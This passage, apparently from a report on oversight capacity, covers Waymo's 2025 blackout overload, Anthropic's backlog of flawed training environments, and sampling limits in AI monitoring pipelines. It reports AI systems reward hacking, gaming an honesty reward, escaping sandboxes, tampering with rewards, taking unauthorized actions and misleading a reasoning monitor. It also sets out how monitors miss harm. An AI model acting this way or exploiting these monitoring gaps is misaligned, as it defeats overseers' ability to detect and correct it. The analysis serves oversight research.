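Approval fatigue develops over a session and may pass with rest. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that there is also a slower, more lasting decline, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less its operator practises the task, and the less prepared they are when something goes wrong. Someone who approves an agent's code all day writes less code, loses the skill needed to judge it, and starts relying on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

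Quick approvals may also create a feedback loop, because developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' reactions. If a tired user's quick approval counts as success, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve, even if nobody intends this. That would weaken scrutiny further.

Mitchell and her co-authors answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a person using a search engine evaluates its results, whereas a person overseeing an agent must authorise its actions while the plan is still unfolding. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that explanations can increase misplaced trust and that no interface removes the strain of a long session. The third is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary.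 They answer that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on worn-out reviewers' preferences could reward the behaviour that oversight should catch.

The evidence for a lasting decline is weaker than the evidence for careless approval. It comes mostly from older work on automation, developers' accounts of their experience, and studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing. Mitchell and her co-authors describe the training loop as a risk, not something they have observed. The high rejection rate for Claude's plans suggests that users can still disagree with an agent when a question seems worth their attention.

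If they are right, breaks would not be enough. In Turan's terms, a break brings ℓ back to zero, but lost skill lowers the reliability that a rested reviewer starts with. Mitchell and her co-authors therefore recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, and that employers plant known errors to check whether reviewers still catch them. If rested reviewers caught fewer planted errors of the same difficulty each month, that would suggest they were losing skill rather than getting tired.

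## Two review queues that overflowed: Waymo in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and Anthropic have each published an account of people receiving more AI-generated review work than they could handle. Waymo's overload developed within hours and left cars stopped in the street until people answered their requests. At Anthropic, the overload built up over months, and faulty training tasks stayed in use.

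### Waymo's remote staff on a normal day

When a Waymo car is unsure how to proceed, it sends a question to a remote assistance team. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the car's software can use or reject the team's advice, and the staff don't drive the car or watch it continuously.

In February 2026, two months after the blackout, about 70 of these staff were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo employs 70 remote operators, but the total must be higher, because a round-the-clock service needs more than one shift.

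The ratio doesn't show how busy the staff were, because that depends on how often cars ask for help and how long each answer takes. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies, including Waymo, answered a written inquiry from Senator Ed Markey, but none disclosed how often remote staff step in. Outsiders therefore can't calculate Waymo's spare capacity on a normal day.

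### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* describes these confirmations as a precaution from its early deployment that had worked in smaller outages. This time many cars requested confirmation at once for the same reason, whereas the queue formula assumes that requests are independent.

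The times in the table come from Waymo (2026), a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, and Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprinted San Francisco Chronicle article about text messages between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana.

| Time (approximate, except for the texts) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals go dark. Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them at first, by the company's account |
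| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| 4:00 p.m. | Waymo tells the Chronicle that its cars are still serving the city |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:46 p.m. | Lurie texts Mawakana that a car is blocking a fire truck |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars |
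| 8:24 p.m. | Mawakana tells Lurie that all the locations are clear, and that they were clear before 7 p.m. |

Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, described an earlier start at a hearing on 2 March 2026, saying that problems with the cars began almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco. It is also unclear how much the mayor's messages influenced the suspension. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Lurie says that he asked Waymo to take its cars off the road and that it complied, while Waymo attributes the decision to conditions on the streets. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which suggests that it had no such alert that evening.

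### Stops, retrievals and a jammed phone line

Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. KQED and SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, both reported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars. But only 829 Waymo cars entered the area during those hours, and they made about two stops each on average.

The state's definition covers any stop of that length in which a car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo notes that its total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers as well as stops at dark signals. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even if every stop had happened at one, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings.

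More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that it knew of 62 cases in which its roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved a car, and two in which emergency crews moved one themselves. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

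Carroll's staff called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Thirty-one calls is a small number for an evening of city-wide disruption, and some may have been repeat calls after a long wait. Other callers may have been using the line too, but Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers to first responders. The overload therefore made it harder for the city to report the disruption to Waymo.

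### Why the queue overflowed

Waymo says the blackout caused a spike in requests and a backlog. This fits the test for saturation, since staff usually answer the same question promptly on a quiet day. But a shortage of staff may not fully explain the backlog. If the 7,000 crossings were spread evenly between noon and the suspension of service, there were about 19 a minute. Even if every crossing had needed a one-minute check, the checks would have occupied about 19 people, well below the 70 on duty two months later.

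Something else must have used up the capacity. Requests may have come in a much sharper burst after 5 p.m., each check may have taken several minutes, or the staff may have been busy with cars in other cities. Waymo's filing does not report how many requests came in or how long each took to handle, so it is unclear which of these happened.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith suggests another possibility, which he calls speculation. He has seen companies in the industry use poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than they can handle, and he thinks this can make delays spiral beyond what the shortage alone would cause. He also noticed that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. The order of responses then matters, because helping a car at the back of a jam achieves nothing until the car in front has moved. Each stopped car can also cause more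 stops, much as repeated requests add to the load on an overloaded server.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. The timeline partly supports him. Signals had been dark for about five hours before requests surged, and Waymo kept carrying passengers throughout. Its representatives told the hearing that the electricity company had been too optimistic about when it would restore power, and that Waymo had not cancelled trips immediately because it wanted riders to reach their destinations.

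William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, drew nearly the opposite lesson. He thought the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without human confirmation.

The city's supervisors criticised Waymo's preparation and its secrecy. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, said its support system was adequate for ordinary days but not for disasters. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that in January Waymo refused to give regulators the number of stalled vehicles, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the count of stops three weeks later, but at the hearing it still declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

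### Removing the question

Waymo's main fix follows Riggs's approach. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, and its cars use that information at dark signals. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said that cars in such an outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also described better staffing for major incidents and a system for ranking urgent problems, but it would not tell supervisors how many people it had added.

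The change is a planned form of load shedding. It protects the queue by giving up human confirmation at dark signals when the most signals are dark. This does little harm if remote staff almost always told the cars to go ahead, but Waymo has not said how often they told one to wait. If staff would have told a car to wait at one dark signal in 1,000, about seven cars they would have held back would go ahead on a day with 7,000 crossings. Some of those cars might be safe to cross, since the staff can be wrong too.

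The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), passed more than a year before the blackout, took effect on 1 July 2026. It requires a remote human operator to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, whether they call by phone or through a device in the car. The 53-minute hold was 106 times as long as this limit. The operator must also be able to immobilise the car or get it moved. If officials declare an area off limits, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

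The law requires companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds but sets no similar limit for requests from the cars. A company could answer every fire crew on time while hundreds of its cars waited for advice. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a power regulators can use to restrict a company's fleet size when public safety requires it, which would reduce the number of cars that can request help at once.

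Waymo's cars have since blocked San Francisco's streets in other conditions. On 4 July 2026, three days after the law took effect, cars stopped in traffic lanes around a fireworks show, according to a letter from Lurie described in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026). On 18 November, Waymo paused its service in the city after several cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). Neither report attributes the stoppages to overloaded remote staff, so they aren't evidence of another saturated queue. But crowds and floods can also disrupt many cars at once, and giving the fleet information about a power cut would not help with either.

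### Anthropic's training environments

Anthropic's queue contained tasks for training models by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward when it succeeds at a task. Each task comes in an environment, which includes the tools the model can use and a method of scoring the result. If the scoring has a flaw, the model can earn the reward without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can teach a model to cheat more generally.

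Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company expanded its monitoring after noticing only late in training that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, tended to hack its rewards. The monitoring grew from a handful of classifiers to an automated review of every environment before and during training. When the review flagged an environment, a person had to decide whether the problem was real.

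In an early sign of trouble in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" during training, even in tasks that had never mentioned one. It had also learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments involved.

By the spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and flaws were appearing faster than staff could filter out or fix them. The company doesn't say how large the backlog was or how many reviewers it had. Such a backlog can grow unnoticed. Suppose the automated review flags 10% of new environments and people can judge five flags a day. They can keep up with 50 new environments a day. At 60 a day, they fall behind by only one flag daily, but after three months of working days about 60 flagged environments are waiting. Automating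 the first stage doesn't prevent this, because the whole process is still limited by how many flags people can judge at the second.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Teams rebuilt the software and the review process, and the people who had made the environments tested and repaired them. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in production for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Each flagged environment had to be repaired and recertified before it could be used in another training run.

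The April freeze was a response to the state of the environments. Anthropic ordered a separate pause in the summer, after security incidents involving its models, as Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

The 10% figure is good evidence that faulty environments had been getting past review, because these environments were already in production. It doesn't measure how often the old review failed, because the rebuilt process may have applied stricter standards. A broken task that no model can solve may also be less harmful than other faults, since it may waste training time without teaching the model to cheat.

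### Flags that reviewers dismissed

Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It doesn't say that the reviewers were short of time. They may have hurried because of the backlog, or seen so many false alarms that they stopped trusting the monitor, as the operators at Longford did. They may also have examined a subtle flaw carefully and misjudged it.

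These causes have different remedies. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and working to make its flags more accurate. More accurate flags would help with both distrust and overload, since each false alarm takes a reviewer's time. Stricter criteria alone could worsen an overload if every dismissal took longer.

Another of the problems in April had little to do with capacity. Anthropic discovered that several misconfigurations had caused some training runs to reward or penalise the model's written reasoning, which the company tries to avoid because it could teach a model to hide its thinking. More reviewers might have found the misconfigurations sooner, but the cause was a software fault. Because the month-long freeze dealt with misconfiguration and possible misjudgement as well as saturation, its length can't serve as a measure of the backlog.

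### The link to later misbehaviour

In the summer of 2026, Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws in its environments "may have contributed", and that its quality control work may have prevented something worse. It doesn't regard cheating in training as the only cause. In three of the incidents, for example, someone had mistakenly left internet access open in another organisation's test environment.

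To examine the link, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the resulting model attacked systems outside its sandbox and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

The before-and-after comparison is fairly strong evidence that heavy exposure to flawed environments can cause serious misbehaviour. It is much weaker evidence about the incidents, because Anthropic chose the 80 environments for their flaws, while a production run mixes flawed environments with many sound ones. Nobody has shown how much harm a small share of flawed environments causes, or whether harm rises in proportion to that share. A test that varied the share would come closer to showing how much harm a review backlog can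 cause.

### Why one overload was obvious and the other was not

The clearest difference between the two queues is what could happen while an item waited. A Waymo car that had requested confirmation stayed where it was until someone answered, so the check failed closed. At Anthropic, an environment could remain in training before anyone had confirmed or repaired its flaw, so the review failed open in practice, whether or not anyone had chosen that design.

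This explains much of the difference in visibility. If Waymo's cars had driven on after a minute without an answer, the backlog might have gone unnoticed outside the company unless one of them crashed. If Anthropic had removed every environment from training as soon as the monitor flagged it, the engineers who had built the unused tasks would probably have complained as they piled up.

The delays also differed in whom they affected and how easily outsiders could see the problem. Waymo's stopped cars obstructed drivers and fire crews who had no connection to the company and had reason to complain, and passers-by posted videos within hours. Few people outside Anthropic could have seen a flawed environment. Even inside the company, reward hacking can look like success because a model that exploits the scoring earns high scores, and a wrongly dismissed flag looks like a completed review.

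The surge at Waymo was also easy to recognise because requests rose sharply within about an hour, and the load would have fallen when the power returned even if nobody had acted. Anthropic's production of environments was growing as part of its normal business, so there was no clear point at which the load became an emergency and no reason to expect it to fall. Witnesses could immediately connect a blocked fire truck to a particular Waymo car, but months later Anthropic was still unsure whether its flawed environments had influenced its models' behaviour.

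Waymo's failure was easy to notice, but it was not harmless. Stopping is usually cautious when one car can't resolve a situation, but it is much less safe when hundreds of cars do it in a city where ambulances need to get through. Smith has argued for years that industry standards should set a minimum for the state a self-driving car reaches when it can't continue. He thinks a car has arguably failed to reach a safe state if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. A car that pulled over before requesting help would also fail closed, with less risk to everyone else, although on a jammed street it may have no room to pull over.

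Holding back a training environment delays Anthropic's work, wastes computing power and may let competitors gain ground, but it endangers nobody on the street. Waymo's system failed closed and Anthropic's did not, even though failing closed was more dangerous to the public at Waymo than it would have been at Anthropic. The two companies' fixes went in opposite directions. Waymo now lets its cars cross dark signals in a marked blackout without requesting confirmation, so a mistake could go unseen until it causes an accident. Anthropic now keeps a repaired environment out of training until it passes a new review, so the next backlog should show up as a delay, and staff waiting to train a model will have a reason to press for quicker approvals.

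## Automated monitors: sampling, false alarms and follow-up

AI companies also use monitors to watch the agents that their own staff use. As in Anthropic's review of its training environments, people decide which flags point to real problems. Much of this monitoring is offline, so the monitor reads a transcript after the agent has acted. The agents don't wait for these checks, so a shortage of capacity causes no noticeable delay, and whatever exceeds capacity goes unchecked.

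### Five stages, each with its own capacity

A harmful transcript leads to a response only if it gets through five stages.

1. **Selection.** The company chooses which transcripts the monitor will read. The computing power it sets aside for monitoring limits the number, and the monitor can't read a session that nobody recorded.
2. **Scoring.** The monitor scores each transcript for how suspicious it looks and flags those above a threshold.
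3. **Filtering.** A second check, such as a more capable model, discards flags that look false.
4. **Human review.** Staff read the remaining flags and judge them. They can read only so many in a week.
5. **Response.** Someone stops the agent, repairs the damage or fixes the cause. Staff can run only a few investigations at once, and a late one may achieve little.

Losses compound from one stage to the next. If each of five stages keeps 90% of the harmful transcripts that reach it, 59% lead to a response. If one stage keeps only 20%, the total drops to 13%. Perfecting one of the other four stages would then raise the total to about 15%, while doubling the share kept by the weak stage would raise it to 26%. The weakest stage therefore largely determines the result, and a company that improves another stage may gain little.

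### A base-rate example

Suppose a company's agents produce 10 million transcripts a month, 10 of which are harmful. A monitor reads them all, detecting 90% of the harmful transcripts and wrongly flagging 0.01% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags nine harmful transcripts and about 1,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of its flags are correct, even though the monitor is very accurate, because harmless transcripts outnumber harmful ones by a million to one.

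The company's staff can read 200 flags a month, about a fifth of those raised. If they choose flags at random, they find about two of the 10 harmful transcripts. If they take flags in order of arrival, the backlog grows by about 800 a month, and a flag raised at the end of the first month waits about four months.

The company could instead raise the threshold until the monitor flags only 200 transcripts. Some harmful transcripts would then score too low to be flagged. If the detection rate falls to 60%, the staff still find six harmful transcripts, three times as many as before. Reading the 200 highest-scoring flags at the old threshold would give the same result. Both methods rely on real flags tending to score higher than false ones. If the scores above the old threshold carried no information, the staff would do no better than by choosing flags at random.

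Now suppose that traffic grows tenfold, the share of harmful transcripts stays the same, and the company hires nobody.

| | 10 million transcripts | 100 million transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcripts | 10 | 100 |
| Real flags at the original threshold | 9 | 90 |
| False alarms at the original threshold | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful transcripts found by reading 200 flags at random | 2 | 2 |
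| Harmful transcripts found by raising the threshold to get 200 flags | 6 (if detection is 60%) | 30 (if detection is 30%) |

Staff who choose at random still find two harmful transcripts a month, but that is now 2% of the total, down from 18%. They do as much work and find as many harmful transcripts as before, so they can't tell from their own results that protection has fallen. Raising the threshold works better, but 70 harmful transcripts a month now go undetected, compared with four. Protection declines gradually with either method. To keep detection at 60% with the same staff, the company would need a monitor with a false alarm rate about 14 times lower.

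Wider coverage doesn't help when staff already have more flags than they can read and choose among them at random. If the monitor read only a fifth of the original 10 million transcripts, it would raise about 200 flags, two of them real. The staff would read all the flags and find both real ones, the same number they find with full coverage. Full coverage improves the result only when the company also ranks or filters the flags.

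These figures assume that reviewers recognise every harmful transcript they read. In the baggage-screening experiment described earlier, people missed 30% of targets when 1% of images contained one. At that miss rate, staff reading random flags would find about one harmful transcript a month. Ranking the flags also helps reduce misses, because it raises the share of harmful transcripts among those staff read from 1% to 3%.

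### Filtering before people read

A second automated check can increase the number of transcripts that can be monitored before staff become saturated. Suppose a slower, more capable model rereads the 1,009 flags in the example and discards 90% of the false ones and 10% of the real ones. About 108 flags remain, eight of them real, and the staff can read them all. This filter raises their saturation point from about 2 million transcripts a month to about 18 million.

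At 100 million transcripts, however, the filter passes on about 1,080 flags. Staff who review a random 200 of these find 15 of the 100 harmful transcripts. The filter also loses more than 10% of the real flags if it is most likely to miss the harmful transcripts that the first check only barely flagged.

Computing power limits the earlier stages, so companies look for a first check that uses little of it and leaves less for the more demanding check to review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic uses to find customers who misuse Claude. After each response, Claude gives a short safety assessment of the conversation, including a priority score for human review. This takes little extra computing power because the model has already processed the conversation.

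On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. In 10 million harmless conversations, that rate would produce 100,000 false alarms, far too many for people to read. But if harmful conversations are rare, using self-assessment as a first stage could leave a stronger classifier with little more than 1% of conversations to check.

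Self-assessment would miss about a fifth of what the stronger classifier flags, but few of the most serious cases. Zhang and colleagues measured detection against that classifier, so their percentages don't count harm that both methods miss. They report that self-assessment has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. It is less suitable for catching a model's own misbehaviour, since a model that was hiding something could leave it out of the assessment.

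### OpenAI's monitoring of coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI said that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and sent more serious cases for human review within 30 minutes. The trade publication IT Brief UK reports that the system had covered tens of millions of trajectories, or records of agents' runs, in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI's red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to provoke failures. No real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity.

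A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day. A small team could read that many carefully, so these alerts alone probably didn't overwhelm OpenAI's reviewers. But the low number doesn't show how much misbehaviour occurred, because well-behaved agents and a high alert threshold both produce few alerts. The 30-minute figure describes how quickly a case is sent to a reviewer, who may take longer to decide it. An agent can do considerable damage before the case is sent or while it awaits a decision.

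That summer, one employee each from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). They had access to OpenAI's code and the monitor's instructions, and focused on how much agent activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could interfere with the monitoring. METR estimated that OpenAI monitored roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

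This estimate doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's 99.9%. OpenAI's figure was for coding traffic in March, while METR's was for agent traffic more broadly, on a system that OpenAI was already expanding in July. At 75% coverage, even a perfect monitor with unlimited reviewers would miss a quarter of the harmful transcripts if they were spread evenly across all traffic. It could miss more if the unmonitored agents tend to be the experimental ones.

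A gap in coverage counts as saturation only if the company lacks the capacity to read the missing traffic. OpenAI attributed its missing 0.1% mainly to bespoke or local set-ups, which the monitor would not have read even when traffic was low, so the gap is a matter of configuration. The exercise also found weaknesses in the monitoring itself, which extra capacity would not fix. OpenAI told METR that it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this, according to Bot Mutiny.

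### What Anthropic's monitors read

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four of the security-test incidents mentioned earlier. Anthropic found them by searching old transcripts, months after the earliest incident. Anthropic's sampling rates help explain why routine monitoring had not found them first.

An appendix to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes the monitoring of internal use. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's commentary on the report, lists how much of each kind of internal traffic the company's two offline monitors read. In the table, a "completion" is a single model response.

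| Internal traffic | Share that a monitor reads |
|---|---|
| Completions with extended reasoning, from common agent programs | All |
| Completions with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

According to the commentary, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its assessment of misalignment risk all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

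At this sampling rate, the monitor's chance of reading any part of a harmful run depends on whether Anthropic samples whole runs or individual model calls. If it samples whole runs, the chance is 1 in 500. If it samples calls independently, the chance of reading at least one call is 18% for a run of 100 calls and 63% for a run of 500. Anthropic reports that each run in the four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so some may have included hundreds of calls. The monitor would still have to detect the harm from whatever was sampled.

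Sampling is better at finding frequent behavior than rare behavior. If a model did something harmful in 10,000 runs, a 0.2% sample of runs would include about 20 of them. The four incidents involved only seven runs, so the same sample would most likely include none of them.

Anthropic argues that risk is low partly because monitoring would reveal a model that was behaving badly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi replies that Anthropic noticed the incidents only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. The post overstates how many evaluation runs had open internet access, because it counts every transcript in Anthropic's first search, but the criticism holds without that number, at least for rare events.

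Whether the 0.2% rate counts as saturation depends on why Anthropic chose it. A fixed percentage gives each transcript the same chance of being reviewed on a quiet day as on a busy one, so a temporary drop in load would not have helped. If Anthropic kept the rate low because it lacked the capacity to review more, the low rate was a form of load shedding. If it misjudged where the danger lay, extra capacity might have gone to other traffic. The second explanation has some support, because Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of their transcripts afterwards.

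Little of what enters the pipeline reaches human reviewers. At Anthropic, a second stage removes false alarms and passes about 50 trajectories a week, or a little over 200 a month, to researchers. OpenAI's moderate-severity alerts averaged 200 a month. The two figures don't count quite the same thing, and their similarity may be a coincidence, but companies have good reason to set thresholds so that their staff can keep up. If they do, the number of flags reflects how much staff can read and is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave.

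Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of agents. Unless the monitors improve, wider coverage will produce more flags, and the company will need more reviewers, a higher threshold or stricter filtering.

Some activity never entered the monitoring pipeline. The commentary describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored, and who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. One of the agents working on the task deleted a large number of jobs, and people discovered the problem through the deletion itself. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. This was a configuration failure, and more monitoring capacity would not have helped because the activity was never sent to a monitor.

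According to the commentary, a METR employee also spent three weeks in February and March looking for ways around Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since patched. METR's October review was more limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

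### Searching old transcripts

A company that samples too few transcripts can catch what it missed by reviewing stored ones later, but by then the harm has happened. US Representative Casar's office noted in a letter to Anthropic that an incident in April 2026 went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet, and it found three incidents. Because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose incidents quickly, it relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant material. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

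This failure happened during selection, before any monitor had judged the missing transcripts. It looks partly like saturation, since Anthropic says volume and urgency led it to use this method. With fewer transcripts and more time, Anthropic might have gone through them all. But the agent also missed material it should have found, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the same search would have succeeded on a smaller collection.

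Anthropic then ran a much broader search of roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to security. The first stage selected the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed these in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

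The first stage cut the number of transcripts the second stage had to read by a factor of about 52, which also reduced the number of false alarms. If the second stage had a false alarm rate of 0.01%, it would wrongly flag about 920 of the 9.2 million transcripts, compared with about 48,000 if it had read all 481 million. Anthropic doesn't give the actual rate or say how many transcripts people read.

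The search found the four incidents again, so its two stages can detect cases of this kind, although Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like when it ran the search. The result is good evidence that few similar intrusions remain in the collection. It is much weaker evidence about harm that leaves no sign of internet access, such as sabotage of Anthropic's own code, because the first stage would not have passed those transcripts on.

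Even a monitor that reads every transcript can miss an incident by misjudging what it reads. Anthropic tested a new set of offline monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, on its three main incidents. They caught two but would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. By the quiet-day test, this failure counts as deception, whether or not the model intended to deceive.

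Misconfiguration caused another gap. For 11 months, contractors hired by Anthropic's vendors to give feedback on its models used them without the classifiers that block dangerous biological content. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the setting responsible also switched off the logging of flags, so reviewers received no flagged traffic and had no way to tell whether logging was off or no one had made dangerous requests.

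Anthropic later used a model to check everything the contractors had written in about 133 million exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of which came from Anthropic's own teams. According to the commentary on the Risk Report, 62 of the flagged transcripts were unrelated to red-teaming, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. The company therefore had enough capacity to check this traffic, at least afterwards, and saturation didn't cause the original failure.

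### What a flag rate leaves out

Companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that researchers create to include the kind of harmful action a misaligned model might take. The share that the monitor flags measures how well the scoring stage works. Researchers in AI governance have argued that outsiders can't judge a whole monitoring system from this figure, because later filters may discard a correct flag and a reviewer may dismiss it. At the time, Anthropic published how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks reached a person.

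OpenAI instead compared its monitor with employee reports. According to IT Brief UK, the company said the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others they had not. This is reassuring about obvious misbehaviour, but employees may never notice subtle cases, so a monitor can flag everything they report and still have a low detection rate.

The same researchers recommend that companies publish four figures:

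- the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of use
- the share of synthetic attacks that the system sends to human review
- the share of those that reviewers then escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

They add that synthetic attacks must resemble the attacks a real model might attempt, since otherwise the second and third figures mean little.

In the base-rate example, the company could truthfully report that it monitors 100% of transcripts and that its monitor flags 90% of attacks. But if its staff chose flags at random, they would read only 18% of the harmful transcripts. Even the second recommended figure could be misleading, because the company might count flags in an unread backlog as having gone to human review. It would need to count an attack as reviewed only once someone had read the transcript.

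Testing the human stage also uses some of its capacity. If the company planted 50 synthetic attacks a month and had staff read them all, a quarter of their 200 reviews would go to tests. Frequent tests would also make harmful transcripts more common in the queue. People tend to spot such transcripts better when they are more common, so reviewers might do better during the test than in normal work.

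A company that tests its reviewers by planting attacks in a quiet week learns how well they judge flags when they have time to read them. To measure how much protection remains under overload, the company would have to plant attacks when the queue is longest, give them no priority over other flags, and publish the backlog's size with the result.

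## Refusal training and safety classifiers under long inputs and repeated attempts

Unlike offline monitors, refusal training and safety classifiers can stop a harmful response before anyone receives it. They handle each request as it arrives, so they rarely build up a backlog, but they can be overloaded in other ways. An input can be so long that a safety rule is only a small part of what the model has to consider, or someone can keep trying for the same prohibited result until one attempt succeeds.

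### Why rules weaken in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) reports that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. As a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many messages over a long period.

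Training may be part of the reason. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, suggest that developers train models mainly on short sequences, so a long task differs from anything the model was trained on. Another possible reason is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the parts of its input as it writes. *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025) examined cases in which Meta's Llama 3.2 revealed private information, and found that the model had given little attention to the earlier instruction to keep it secret. In a different task, most of the model's attention went to the latest instruction. These findings cover only one model and don't prove that low attention caused the failures.

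The amount of competing material in an input may matter more than the input's length. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an experiment by Wang and Sun in which models read a stream of updates to several values and then had to give the latest value of each. With input length fixed, Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two values to track, but was right less than 5% of the time with 46.

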